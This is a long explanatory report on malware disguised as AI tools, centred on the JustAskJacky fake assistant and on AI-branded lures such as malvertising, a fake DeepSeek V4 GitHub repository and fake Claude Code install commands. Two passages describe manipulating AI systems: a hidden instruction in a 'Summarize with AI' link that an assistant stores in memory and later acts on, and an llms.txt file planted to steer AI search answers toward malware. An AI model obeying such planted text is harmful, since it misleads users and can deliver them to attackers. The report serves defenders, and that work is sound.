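# Microsoft's June 2026 warning that AI adoption creates opportunities for attackers

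## What Microsoft's incident responders said in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, Microsoft security researchers Mary Asaolu and Meaghan Bradshaw gave a talk titled "Securing AI in the Age of Intelligent Threats" at Infosecurity Europe, a cybersecurity conference in London. They warned that organizations adopting artificial intelligence (AI) also give attackers new openings. Their main example was JustAskJacky, a program that looks like an AI assistant but secretly gives criminals access to the computer. Microsoft's Detection and Response Team (DART), which investigates break-ins at customer organizations, brought it to light. Palmer (2026) covered the talk the next day in *AI Adoption Creates New Opportunities for Attackers*, published by the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine.

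Criminals were disguising malware as useful software long before the current interest in AI. The researchers' point was that attackers now disguise it as AI tools because they know employees are looking for such tools. A person keen to try a new assistant may not ask who made it.

### Some malware terms

Malware is software written to do harm. To understand the JustAskJacky case, suppose an accountant searches for a free PDF converter and installs one. The converter works, but during installation it also puts a second piece of code on the computer, which the accountant never sees.

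The converter is a trojan, a program that does what it advertises, or appears to, while secretly doing harm. The hidden second piece is a backdoor, code that lets an attacker run commands on the computer remotely. The backdoor periodically connects over the internet to a machine the attacker controls, called the command-and-control server, and carries out any instructions it finds there. Switching the computer off would normally stop the backdoor, so the installer has added a scheduled task that starts it again each morning. Any arrangement that restarts malware after a reboot is called persistence.

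At this point the accountant may have lost nothing. Whoever runs the server can decide later how to use the backdoor. They often use it to send an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and similar data. A stolen session can be more useful than a stolen password because the website already treats the accountant as logged in and won't ask for the password again. The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a market in which infostealer operators sell stolen logins to buyers, who may go on to steal data, extort the victim or deploy ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. The person who tricks an employee may therefore not know the person who later attacks the company.

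Malware often combines several of these functions. Microsoft said StilachiRAT, a trojan its responders uncovered in an earlier investigation, could evade detection, persist on a machine and send out sensitive data.

### Three claims, three roles for AI

Asaolu and Bradshaw made three claims that are easy to run together, because all of them contain the word "AI".

One claim was that criminals use fake AI tools to deliver malware. AI is only the bait, and the attack relies on people in 2026 installing AI tools without much thought. An attacker needs no AI to write or run a backdoor, and could do the same damage by hiding it in a PDF converter.

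Bradshaw also said that "nearly half of AI code contains flaws", which attackers can exploit to compromise applications or data. The attacker does not have to fool anybody if a developer gets flawed code from an AI model and the company puts it into use. Palmer named no study behind the figure. "Nearly half" could refer to programs, samples in a test or lines of code, which would be very different findings, and a "flaw" could be anything from a harmless mistake to a weakness that lets an attacker in.

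Asaolu said that "the same AI that's useful can be easily manipulated by threat actors", and that Microsoft's researchers had seen this in social engineering, meaning attacks that work by deceiving people, and in their daily investigations. "Manipulated" could mean that criminals misuse AI as a tool, for instance by having a chatbot write a convincing email in the style of a company's finance director, or that they subvert an organization's own AI assistant so that it serves someone else. Her mention of social engineering suggests the first meaning, but the verb fits the second better, and she may well have meant both. Microsoft (2026), introducing that year's *Digital Defense Report*, called AI "both a tool and a target" for attackers.

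Subversion is probably the less familiar idea. Microsoft has illustrated it with a story about a chief financial officer who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The link behind the button contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain cloud company as the best, and the officer's AI assistant stores it in memory. Weeks later, the officer gets biased advice on cloud providers and has no reason to suspect the blog post. The officer and the cloud company are fictional, but Microsoft reported numerous real attempts to plant recommendations this way, some or most of which may have failed.

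Which meaning Asaolu intended matters because a company can limit what its own assistant reads and remembers, but cannot control the chatbot a criminal uses to write emails.

JustAskJacky is evidence only for the bait claim. In the account of the case, an employee installed a malicious program, with no weakness in AI-written code and no manipulation of a genuine AI system. This is easy to miss in Palmer's article, which presents the case straight after Bradshaw's remark about flawed code, as proof that the danger is "not a theoretical concept". Even if every detail of the case is correct, it doesn't support the "nearly half" figure.

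### What DART sees and what it misses

DART consists of infrastructure specialists, forensic analysts who reconstruct events from the traces left on computers, and threat hunters who search networks for intruders that no alarm has caught. Zophar (2025) reported in *Meet DART, the people behind Microsoft Incident Response* that the team handled more than 4,500 engagements in 2024. This is not a count of attacks, because DART also does preventive work, such as compromise assessments that look for hidden risks when there is no active breach, and Zophar did not separate the two. The team has worked in 54 countries and regions, according to Microsoft's *Cybersecurity IR workshop you shouldn't miss* (2026).

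An emergency case tends to start with one visible sign of trouble. In Microsoft's *Retail at risk* (2025), the sign was an alert at a retail company about a possible web shell, a script that an intruder plants on a web server to run commands. Investigators found a malicious file on the retailer's server for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and from there uncovered a much larger intrusion. Sometimes the attacker is still inside when the responders arrive. In one such case, according to Microsoft, the team took 30 minutes to find intelligence that nobody else working on the incident had found. DART passes new techniques and artifacts from its cases to Microsoft's threat intelligence staff, who use them to build new detections that can protect other customers.

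This way of working gives DART unusually detailed knowledge of individual break-ins, but only from a selected sample. A case reaches DART only if an organization notices something wrong, or worries enough to pay for a check, and then chooses Microsoft and can afford the bill. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) cautions that only large organizations will be able to afford it. Home users and small firms download AI tools too, but they are largely missing from the caseload, as are attacks that ordinary antivirus software stopped and attacks that nobody noticed.

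The effect probably shows in the team's own statistics. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft listed data theft in 37% of the cases where investigators could work out what the attacker wanted, extortion in 33%, and destruction or ransomware in 19%. In another 7%, attackers were building infrastructure, possibly for use against other targets, and 4% were purely espionage. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden, so some of the gap between 33% and 4% may exist because victims are more likely to notice extortion.

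The figures on how attackers got in are even less useful for assessing fake AI assistants, because they have no category for fake AI software. DART's investigators found no entry route in 20% of cases. They attributed 11% to attacks on internet-facing applications, 11% to the use of valid accounts, 10% to social engineering and 6% to phishing. Drive-by compromise, in which a visit to a website leads to infection, rose from 1% to 4% in a year. (Elsewhere in the same document, Microsoft attributed 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering together, so the two sets of figures must be calculated differently.) An employee who installed JustAskJacky might be counted under social engineering or drive-by compromise, or among the 20% of cases with no known route. DART's investigations can establish that such an infection happened and how it worked, but its published figures don't show how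 often break-ins start this way.

### An accidental find

DART found JustAskJacky while investigating a separate problem for an organization. Bradshaw described the application as "masquerading as an AI assistant". It had a professional-looking interface and a valid digital signature, and it appeared to work normally, but it hid a backdoor with a scheduled task to keep it running.

The responders found the backdoor while investigating a different problem. Such finds are valuable because they reveal some of the infections that raise no alarm and so never bring in responders. This organization had the backdoor on at least one computer and apparently did not know. But it was only one organization, and it already had another problem serious enough to call in outside help. A company with one weakness may be more likely than most to have a second. This case therefore cannot be used to estimate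 how many healthy-looking networks contain the same program.

Palmer wrote that the fake assistant was so good at avoiding detection that it was discovered only because DART was there. It may instead have gone unnoticed because nobody at the organization had been checking what employees installed, in which case a much cruder program might have gone undetected just as long. It is unclear from Palmer's wording whether DART was the first to find JustAskJacky anywhere or only the first to find it on that network.

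Bradshaw said that everyone is excited to use AI in their daily work, and that this excitement often leads to users "putting their guard down" and running programs they know nothing about. An attacker needs to convince only one of them to gain a foothold. She therefore advised organizations to find out which nonstandard applications their employees have installed and remove those with no business purpose.

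The inference is plausible, and Microsoft has since repeated it. In a September post about AI-themed attacks, Microsoft (2026) said that attackers exploit the excitement and urgency people feel about AI. It gave as examples a ChatGPT-themed phishing kit that collected credit card data and a Claude-themed campaign that stole logins. This is hardly independent confirmation, though, because it comes from the same company. The post also gives some reason to doubt how special AI is. Microsoft called the AI-themed message today's version of the fake invoice or shipping notification, and said the underlying tactics are the ones attackers have always used. People let their guard down for invoices too, so showing that AI makes them more careless would require comparing how often employees fall for AI lures and ordinary ones. Palmer's account of the talk includes no such comparison. The JustAskJacky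 case does support the weaker claim that an AI assistant makes a good enough disguise.

### How much is on the record

Almost everything public about the talk comes from one trade-press report, Palmer's article in a magazine that shares the conference's name. The Infosecurity Europe conference page, apparently written before the event, described a stage for AI and cloud security and another for the Microsoft ecosystem, but it listed no sessions and described the programme as "coming soon". Searches found no listing of the talk, slides or recording.

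There is no strong reason to distrust Palmer, who quoted both speakers directly and at some length. But the news story is short, and Palmer did not identify the organization, even by industry, or say when DART found the program, how many computers had it, what the separate investigation was about, or whether the attackers ever used their access. The speakers' connection to DART is also a little unclear. Palmer presented the talk as advice from the team but introduced Asaolu and Bradshaw only as Microsoft researchers, and Bradshaw said "they found" when she described the discovery, so she may have been relaying colleagues' work.

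Microsoft usually tells its customers more than this. Each report in the team's Cyberattack Series explains how the attack happened, how the breach was discovered, how the investigators removed the attacker and how others can avoid a similar attack. *Help on the line* (2026), for example, covers a break-in that began with a fake support call. The list of the team's posts on Microsoft's website has an entry for StilachiRAT but none for JustAskJacky.

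Anyone with a copy of JustAskJacky can check a few details in Palmer's article: the program's name, its valid signatures, a backdoor that Palmer said was written in Java, and a scheduled task that runs every four hours.

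## How the JustAskJacky fake assistant works

Analysts outside Microsoft had analyzed JustAskJacky before the London talk. G DATA, a German antivirus company, described it ten months earlier, in August 2025. The fullest account is *JustAskJacky* by Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions. The two companies almost certainly examined the same program. The copy G DATA listed has the same digital fingerprint, a value computed from a file's contents, as one in Alert Overload's *Node Malware / EvilAI* (2025), a security responder's notes on infections. The server that this copy contacts is also on Red Canary's list.

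The program features Jacky, a cartoon woman who answers everyday questions, such as how to repair a bathroom doorknob. Red Canary uses the name JustAskJacky for a family of applications with more than a dozen titles. AskBettyHow, GoAskBobby and CheckWithGilbert are also AI helpers, but ManualReaderPro and OpenMyManual offer product manuals, and ClassicSudoku is a game. Red Canary found that the hidden code behaves the same way under every title, which is consistent with AI being only the bait. People with no interest in chatbots can therefore install the same backdoor while looking for a dishwasher manual.

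### One infection, step by step

The infection begins when the user runs an installer. The attackers built it with Inno Setup, an ordinary tool for packaging Windows programs, and gave it a valid code signature, which identifies a program's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the program since it was signed. The signature makes the installer look legitimate to Windows and the user, but it also names a company that investigators can look up. The installer file often stays in the Downloads folder, where investigators can find it.

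The installer then unpacks a working assistant. According to Alert Overload, the visible part is a simple Windows program wrapped around AI-generated web pages. G DATA found that the assistant's answers come from the same server that sends the hidden commands, so anyone who notices the computer contacting that server could attribute the traffic to the assistant answering questions.

The assistant comes with a copy of Node.js, which it doesn't need, and a malicious script for Node.js to run. Node.js is legitimate software that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, outside a browser. Because the attackers include it, the script will work on computers that don't already have it. They also scrambled the script's code with a publicly available tool to make it hard for analysts to read.

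These files usually go into a folder named after the application, inside the user's own profile. Programs can normally write there without an administrator's permission, so an ordinary employee can complete the installation alone. The folder is a good place for an investigator to look because it contains a file called node.exe and a script, whose name is usually a 36-character string of letters, digits and hyphens. Alert Overload found that OpenMyManual's script was instead called licensekey.js and that TotalUserManuals used script.js.

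The installer then creates a scheduled task for persistence. It reads the task's settings from a small file in a temporary folder. In Red Canary's example, the task has the same long name as the script. From then on, Windows starts the backdoor even if the user never opens the assistant again.

The assistant and the backdoor are separate enough that one can run without the other. In *EvilAI*, security5magics described deleting the script from a fake internet speed test built the same way and finding that the visible application still worked. G DATA, however, describes JustAskJacky as part of a comeback of "true" trojans, in which the useful program and the malware cannot be separated. Its clearest example is a recipe application that reads commands hidden in the blank spaces of its recipes. JustAskJacky's backdoor looks more like a separate component added to the installer, although the shared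 server does connect it to the assistant.

When the task runs, the script looks up the installed Windows version and an identifier that Windows assigned to the computer, then sends both to the command-and-control server. An earlier post on the same blog, security5magics' *EvilAI* (2025), decoded one of these messages from a different copy of JustAskJacky. The message was labelled "heartbeat" and contained the computer's identifier, a session identifier, the malware's version number (0.0.2), the Windows version and one empty field. It contained no passwords or documents. The attackers could use it to count their infected machines and recognize each one when it checked in again.

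The script disguises its messages before sending them. It combines the data with a key using XOR, an operation that the same key reverses, and then uses Base64 to turn the result into plain text characters. In the message that security5magics decoded, the key was in the first 16 bytes, so anybody who captured the message could read it. The disguise may still get past a tool that looks for suspicious words. The server addresses are conspicuous because many begin with "api", followed by 18 random letters and digits and ".com", a pattern few genuine companies would choose.

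The last step gives the attackers control. The server can answer a heartbeat with more JavaScript, encoded in the same way, which the script decodes and runs immediately in memory. Because the new code doesn't have to be saved to disk, an investigator may later find the script, the task and records of network connections, but no copy of the commands the attackers sent.

To check that this works, the blogger redirected the speed-test malware to a stand-in server on the same test machine. The stand-in sent an instruction to display a message box reading "Hello from server", and the malware displayed it. A real attacker could have sent almost any code instead. When the genuine server replied on 22 September 2025, it sent an empty list of commands.

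### Java, JavaScript and the four-hour task

This chain differs in two details from Palmer's account of the Microsoft talk. Palmer wrote that the backdoor is "written in Java", but Red Canary, Alert Overload and security5magics all found JavaScript, a different language, in at least two copies between them. A Java version is possible, but nobody else seems to have described one, and the most likely explanation is that Palmer or a speaker shortened "JavaScript". Microsoft knew the technique, since its *Threat actors misuse Node.js to deliver malware and other malicious payloads* (2025) had described malicious advertisements, disguised installers and scheduled tasks more than a year before the talk. The error could lead someone checking a computer to search for Java and overlook node.exe.

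Palmer's four-hour schedule is harder to explain, because G DATA said that Jacky's code starts at random times several times a day, and security5magics saw a cycle of roughly 12 hours in the related speed-test application.

*EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks*, which the security company Trend Micro published in September 2025, describes a task that starts at 10:51 each morning and repeats every four hours for 24 hours, so it runs six times a day.

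Trend Micro's report covers several applications, and the traces around this task point to one called PDF Editor rather than JustAskJacky. Trend Micro found a shortcut, a second scheduled task and a startup entry beside it, all named after PDF Editor. The script was in the Temp folder, and Trend Micro noted that such scripts have names ending in "or", "ro" or "of". *You don’t find ManualFinder, ManualFinder finds you*, from the security monitoring company Expel, describes a scheduled task that ran a script with one of these endings, also from the Temp folder, in an infection with another application, ManualFinder. Researchers at Expel attribute both PDF Editor and ManualFinder to a family they call BaoLoader. The scripts in Red Canary's JustAskJacky examples don't have these endings and are in the application's own folder.

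The four-hour task in Trend Micro's report therefore probably belongs to BaoLoader, and Palmer's article may have taken the detail from that report. Both texts describe the malware as having "professional-looking interfaces and valid digital signatures", and both explain in nearly the same words that these make it hard to tell from legitimate software. Either the speakers or Palmer may have used Trend Micro's report for background. If so, the four-hour schedule could be PDF Editor's and not that of the program DART found at its client.

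DART may also have found a version of JustAskJacky with a four-hour schedule, since the attackers can put any timing in the settings file. Or, because Windows can add a random delay to a scheduled task, a task that repeats every few hours might look random to G DATA. The interval alone doesn't identify a malware family. RSM, a consulting firm, documented another Node.js backdoor that runs every four hours and, like JustAskJacky, gets its task from a settings file. A copy of the file from DART's case would settle the question.

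### EvilAI, TamperedChef and other names

These programs are easily confused because security companies disagree about what to call them. Trend Micro uses "EvilAI" for a broad group that includes JustAskJacky, PDF Editor, Manual Finder, Recipe Lister and Tampered Chef. Each offers a useful application, usually signed, that hides malicious activity. Red Canary treats JustAskJacky and Tampered Chef as distinct threats because it found no overlap in their JavaScript files or in the companies that signed them.

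The name "TamperedChef" has an especially confusing history. *The history of AppSuite* (Walton, 2025) explains that it began as a joke name for the recipe application with the hidden commands. After a post on Twitter, people mistakenly started using it for PDF Editor, and the name stuck. Walton, a researcher at Expel, found no connection between the two applications. The recipe application's certificates belonged to companies in Ukraine and Great Britain, while BaoLoader's operators mostly used companies in Panama and Malaysia.

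Acronis, another security company, then used the name for a campaign of fake PDF editors and manual readers. It told The Hacker News that it wanted to stay consistent with other companies' publications (*TamperedChef Malware*, 2025). In May 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reviewed these campaigns and divided them into three clusters, which it believes are distinct groups. It placed JustAskJacky and ManualReaderPro in the cluster that Acronis had studied, and AppSuite PDF, the parent product of PDF Editor, in another.

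| | JustAskJacky | PDF Editor and AppSuite | Recipe Lister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | EvilAI | EvilAI | EvilAI |
| Red Canary | JustAskJacky | Browser Assistant | Tampered Chef |
| Walton | Not classified | BaoLoader | TamperedChef |
| Unit 42 | CL-UNK-1110 | CL-CRI-1089 | CL-CRI-1089, judging by its signer |

The companies group some of these programs differently. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2025) groups a calendar application called Calendaromatic with the recipe application, while Unit 42 groups it with AppSuite PDF. But both treat JustAskJacky as separate from PDF Editor, and Trend Micro's own evidence supports this. Two of the six signing companies that Trend Micro listed also appear on Red Canary's list for JustAskJacky. Walton connects another two to BaoLoader and one to the original recipe application. "EvilAI" is therefore a reasonable label for a method of attack,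 but it does not identify one set of attackers, and what another of these programs did to its victims is poor evidence of what JustAskJacky did.

### What the attackers did next

After JustAskJacky was installed, Red Canary saw only several reconnaissance commands, which gather information about a computer. It thought the attackers were probably using them to choose victims for a later stage. The security5magics blogger concluded from the empty field in the heartbeat message that the program was probably not yet armed, but the message is outgoing, so the empty field is weak evidence of what a server might send back.

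In Trend Micro's wider group, the malware also searched for antivirus products, checked whether Microsoft Edge or Google Chrome was running and forced them to close. It then copied two files, Web Data and Preferences, from each browser's profile. Trend Micro interpreted this as stealing credentials. That may be right, but Chrome normally keeps saved passwords in a different file, and these two contain search and browser settings, among other things. Copying them would also suit someone who wanted to redirect searches to earn advertising money.

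Expel's threat report for the third quarter of 2025 gave some support to that reading. Expel had not seen BaoLoader's operators steal credentials or install remote access tools, and it described their main business as affiliate fraud (collecting commissions dishonestly). It still considered the backdoor a risk because the operators could use it for something else at any time.

Other investigators have seen malware labeled EvilAI steal data. PacketWatch's *Evil Vibes* describes an infection that started with a Google advertisement for an AI-powered manual finder. The malware collected session cookies, which keep a user logged in. Its disguise resembles the manual readers in the JustAskJacky family, but BaoLoader uses similar disguises, and the EvilAI label is too broad to identify the family.

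A quiet backdoor may also become active later. *The Silent Watchers* (Nist, 2026), a report for the security company Trinity Cyber, described a 2025 campaign whose operators waited about 56 days before sending the command that switched on data theft. Nist hypothesizes that the people behind these applications are collecting access to computers for future attacks. According to Expert Insights' *Windows Users at Risk From Obfuscated JavaScript Malware, Acronis Warns*, Acronis considered several motives for the cluster that includes JustAskJacky, such as selling access to other criminals, stealing data from healthcare organizations and preparing for ransomware. Acronis also thought the attackers might turn to espionage if they came across a valuable computer. The Hacker News reported that some versions had facilitated advertising fraud, the only one of these aims supported by direct evidence.

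These companies' methods make it hard to choose between the explanations. Red Canary tries to catch intruders early, and Nist acknowledged that Trinity Cyber had never seen the later commands because it blocks the earlier stages. Both would see few completed attacks even if the attackers were completing them elsewhere. DART's client had the backdoor without knowing it, so its computers might have shown what happens when nobody intervenes, but Palmer mentions only that the malware sent telemetry.

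### How common it was, and whether it is still active

Red Canary ranked JustAskJacky second among the threats it saw in 2025 and found it at 7.4% of its customers. The company says the data behind its annual ranking exclude false positives, confirmed tests and low-severity detections of unwanted software. An organization counts toward the 7.4% even if only one of its laptops was infected. The figure cannot be applied to home users or to companies that do not pay for monitoring. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that DART's discovery was not an isolated case.

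Red Canary saw infections across many industries and judged that the attackers were not targeting particular victims. Acronis found its cluster most often in healthcare, construction and manufacturing, and suggested that this was because people in those industries use specialized equipment and search online for the manuals.

Other published numbers are less useful. Trend Micro's early tables list 56 cases for all of Europe but 58 for France alone, so the two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. Unit 42 found about 12,000 instances of fake productivity software among its customers across all three of its clusters, but gave no separate figure for JustAskJacky's cluster.

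Red Canary traced related samples back to December 2024, under other names, and first saw JustAskJacky around the middle of 2025. The family peaked that autumn, rising from outside Red Canary's ten most widespread threats in September to first place in October, where it stayed through December. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2026), published in January, reported that December's activity was only a fifth of October's.

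JustAskJacky had dropped out of the top ten by the following month's edition of Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2026). In a video briefing, Red Canary (2026) suggested that the security industry had become better at detecting it. Nist also reported that JustAskJacky had not appeared in Trinity Cyber's data in 2026. Microsoft was therefore warning about a program whose known peak was about eight months earlier. DART's discovery is still plausible, because a scheduled task can keep an old infection running long after the attackers stop distributing the installer.

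The campaign may have continued after the JustAskJacky name disappeared. Nist estimated that operators of this kind change their applications' names and functions every two to four weeks. Acronis saw the group it tracked switch to more readable server addresses in late 2025, which would make the random-looking ones a less reliable clue. Unit 42 still described JustAskJacky's cluster as active and significant in May 2026.

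An attack early that year used the same method with different details. On 2 February, according to Alert Overload's *EvilAI Update* (2026), a user clicked a Google advertisement and downloaded usermanualvault, a supposed tool for finding manuals. It came in a different type of installer, and the task that ran its Node.js script was named "Application Maintenance", whereas JustAskJacky's task had a string of random characters for a name. Alert Overload classified it as EvilAI, but that label does not establish whether the same people were responsible. Others have also kept using the basic design. *QuartzLine*, published in October 2026 by Christine Billie and James Parsons of Expel, describes a working PDF viewer that contains a backdoor.

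## How people looking for AI tools are led to malware

JustAskJacky does nothing until someone downloads and runs its installer, so its operators first have to reach people who want such a program. Other criminals also need people to install their malware, and many attract them by using the name of a well-known AI product. Microsoft described four of these campaigns in a report on AI brands as bait. It believes the attackers only used the names of products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and did not break into the companies behind them.

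### Search results and advertisements

Malvertising is online advertising that leads people to malware or scams. In the simplest version, an employee searches for an AI tool, clicks a sponsored result and lands on an imitation of the maker's website. The attacker then needs the employee to download and open a file. Push Security's *InstallFix* points out that this route avoids email, so a company's mail filter has nothing to inspect. Because the employee was looking for the software, they also have less reason to be suspicious than someone who receives an unexpected attachment. Trend Micro's *InstallFix and Claude Code* describes a user who trusted a fake page because it had appeared as a Google advertisement.

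The advertiser's name on an online ad is weak evidence of who runs the page it links to. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026), the security company Cato Networks found Google ads for fake copies of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running under the names of unrelated businesses. One Codex ad still contained scraps of text about health products. Cato suspects that criminals hijacked the businesses' advertising accounts, but could not prove it. If they did, a check on the advertiser's identity would have found a real company.

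Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* traces an attack from a download on a fake Claude site to a backdoor. The British security company thought the site was probably part of a malvertising campaign. Its colors and fonts resembled those of the real site, but it had only a handful of links, and most led back to the front page. It offered a supposed product, "Claude-Pro Relay", as an archive of about 505 MB.

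The installer inside put three files in the Startup folder so that Windows would run the malware at every login. One was a genuine, signed updater for G DATA's antivirus software. The updater loads a library from its own folder when it starts, and the second file was a malicious library with the expected name. This technique is called DLL sideloading. The library decrypted the third file, which loaded a backdoor. Sophos had not seen the backdoor documented anywhere and named it Beagle. It can run commands, upload and download files, list and delete folders, and uninstall itself.

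According to SecHub's *Fake Claude site installs malware that gives attackers access to your computer*, the installed application launched and behaved as expected, so the victim would have had little reason to worry. A visitor could still have noticed the site's dead-end links, and an investigator could find the three files in the Startup folder. The attackers ran the download site and the command-and-control server under the same domain, so a company that blocked it would have stopped new downloads and kept any copy of Beagle already on its network from reaching the server.

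Some advertisements reach people who never searched for an AI tool. On 13 March 2026, a single run of one campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices, according to Microsoft. It probably began on free movie streaming sites, where a click on the video player or a popup led to a page advertising a nonexistent "Awesome AI Windows plugin" for free, high-quality videos. Visitors had to download a program, start it and click a box marked "Continue" before it installed Vidar, an infostealer. The program did nothing suspicious until that click. Microsoft thinks this delay was meant to fool automated analysis systems that cannot click.

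Microsoft attributes the campaign to an initial access broker it calls Storm-3075, a criminal group that gets into computers on behalf of others. Storm-3075 has also distributed other malware this way, much of it signed. The malware in this campaign was signed through a criminal signing service. Microsoft revoked the certificate, and GitHub removed the file it had been hosting. Microsoft says this helped prevent tens of thousands of further infections.

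Microsoft wrote that the run "targeted" 66,000 devices, but did not say how many were infected with Vidar. Most were probably consumer machines, given where the attack started. AI was also a small part of the attraction, since these visitors mainly wanted free films. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly malvertising can spread than of a danger specific to companies adopting AI. It still matters to companies because people sometimes log in to work accounts from home. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *AI-Branded Social Engineering, Phishing, and Malware Delivery Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from Bangladesh's government response team, warns that personal Windows computers run such installers outside any employer's controls.

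Attackers also use social media. *Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025) described a campaign that had advertised fake AI video generators since mid-2024, mostly on Facebook. Visitors typed a description of a video, watched a loading bar and clicked a download button. The site supplied the same malware whatever they typed. The file's name seemed to end in ".mp4", like a video's, because a row of invisible characters pushed the real ending, ".exe", out of view. Warnings about installing unknown software may not help, because victims think they are opening a video.

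This malware had to run twice to complete the infection, so the first run displayed an error message to make the victim try again. Ion and colleagues examined more than 120 of the advertisements and found that they had reached over 2.3 million users in the European Union. They cautioned that reach is an estimate of how many accounts saw an advertisement, not of how many people downloaded anything.

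### The fake DeepSeek V4 repository

GitHub is a website where programmers publish software on project pages called repositories, which anybody can create. On 24 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed an AI model called V4. Within hours, somebody opened a GitHub organization named DeepSeek-V4, created a repository and published two files for download. Microsoft estimated that this took about 45 minutes. The attacker copied DeepSeek's whale logo from a real repository and V4's benchmark scores from the official announcement, so much of the page was accurate.

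About four hours later, Microsoft's security software recorded the first download by a victim. Earlier downloads may have occurred on computers without that software.

The attacker could act this quickly because they had prepared the malware in advance. Microsoft's list of technical traces shows that one of the campaign's loaders, which are programs that fetch other malware, was already circulating on 12 April, twelve days before DeepSeek's preview. The same loader appeared under names borrowed from GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi and several other AI products, including FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. For DeepSeek, the attacker only had to make a new page, and they could do the same whenever another AI tool was in the news.

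Over the next three days the attacker changed the files three times, by Microsoft's count, while keeping their names and the download page the same. Each change gave the files new digital fingerprints, so a security product that recognized one version by its fingerprint would miss the next. By the fourth day the repository had 91 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 27 forks, or copies under other accounts. Microsoft could not confirm how many of these came from real users, but they would have made the project look trusted to visitors.

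On 28 April, Microsoft tried the searches that an interested person might make:

| Site | Search | Where the fake repository appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | DeepSeek-V4 installer | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 install | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 | Second of 169 |
| Bing | Deepseek v4 weights github | First, above DeepSeek's official page on Hugging Face |
| Google | DeepSeek v4 weights github | With two of its forks, three of the top four results |

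Microsoft saw no sign of paid advertising. The attacker had labelled the repository with phrases such as "deepseek-v4-download" and "deepseek-v4-installer", and DeepSeek had not published an official V4 repository on GitHub, so there was no genuine one to compete with it. Both web searches in the table include the word "github", so they don't show what somebody would have found by typing only "DeepSeek V4" into Google or Bing.

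The attacker also targeted AI search engines, which use a language model to read web pages and compose an answer. The repository contained a file called llms.txt, the name some websites give to a summary of their contents for language models. The file repeated the same phrases about installing and downloading V4. An AI search engine that relied on it could recommend the repository in its answer, and the user might never see the competing results.

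Microsoft lists AI-assisted search among the ways people found the page, but its published tests cover only GitHub, Bing and Google, so it is hard to tell how much the file contributed. There is some evidence that the approach can work, as Push Security mentions that Bing's AI search results had promoted fake repositories for OpenClaw, an AI agent.

Victims still had to download an archive, unpack it and run the program inside, and several clues might have stopped them. The repository contained almost nothing besides a description, a license and some nearly empty folders. One account had made all nine changes to the repository in a single burst on 24 April. The software license given in the description did not match the one in the repository's settings. Each archive was 102 MB, far too small to hold a model like V4. Somebody new to GitHub would probably have missed these clues, though a programmer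 might have noticed them.

GitHub removed the organization, the repository and the operator's account after Microsoft reported them. But in October, *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported that attackers were again using GitHub, this time to give Windows users signed malware posing as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Installation guides with a malicious command

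Programmers often install a tool by copying a command from its website into a terminal, a window for typing commands. The command downloads a program from a web address and runs it immediately, so whoever controls the address can run anything on the programmer's computer.

Attackers exploit the habit by copying the installation page of a popular tool and changing the command. Push Security named this technique InstallFix, and Cohen (2026) dates its first public description to 6 March 2026. The main target was Claude Code. Google advertisements led victims to a nearly perfect copy of Anthropic's page, with the same layout, branding and sidebar. On some of these pages, clicking anything else took victims to the real site. The command installed Amatera, an infostealer that its developers rent to other criminals.

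The name InstallFix comes from ClickFix, an older trick in which a page shows a fake error or a test to prove that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to paste in a command to get past it. InstallFix victims are easier to trick because they already want to install something and expect to paste a command, while ClickFix victims have to be convinced of a problem that doesn't exist. AI coding tools have also attracted many people with no programming background, who may not know that a pasted command can do harm.

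The technique spread quickly. Expel's *InstallFix* called fake Claude Code instructions commonplace a month after Push Security's report. By August, *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026) was describing sponsored search results that led Mac users to a fake Codex download page. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported further attacks on Mac users in October.

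The best chance to stop the attack is before the victim presses Enter, since the command contains the address it will contact. But attackers can disguise the address, and few people read it. After that, the job falls to security software. In the case that Trend Micro investigated, the command started mshta, an old Windows component that can run scripts from the web. Trend Micro's software noticed mshta opening a command window and shut down the chain before the last piece of malware ran. (Trend Micro's introduction calls the malware "state-linked espionage", but the technical evidence in the same report points to RedLine, an ordinary infostealer.)

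Advertising companies and scanners can also look for the pages, but some attackers hide them. One version of the fake Codex page showed a harmless product page to anyone not using a Mac, according to Help Net Security's *Fake OpenAI Codex download tricks macOS users into installing malware*. A scanner running on another system would have found nothing wrong.

Checking a website's address does not protect people when the attacker's page is on the real site. Claude lets users publish documents and small applications, known as artifacts, at Anthropic's own web address. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) describes an attack in which people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app saw an advertisement that led to an artifact criminals had published on the genuine Claude domain. The artifact delivered SectopRAT, a trojan that steals information, to at least 29 organizations on 21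 and 22 July 2026. Notebookcheck put the page's views at 7,100.

In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide can be used to empty* described a similar case, in which a Google ad led to a fake Claude Code guide on a shared Claude page. Anthropic can stop such attacks by deleting the page, so its speed matters. AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* reports that one page stayed up for 16 hours after AdGuard reported it to the company, and had received roughly 21,000 visits by the time it came down.

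### Browser extensions

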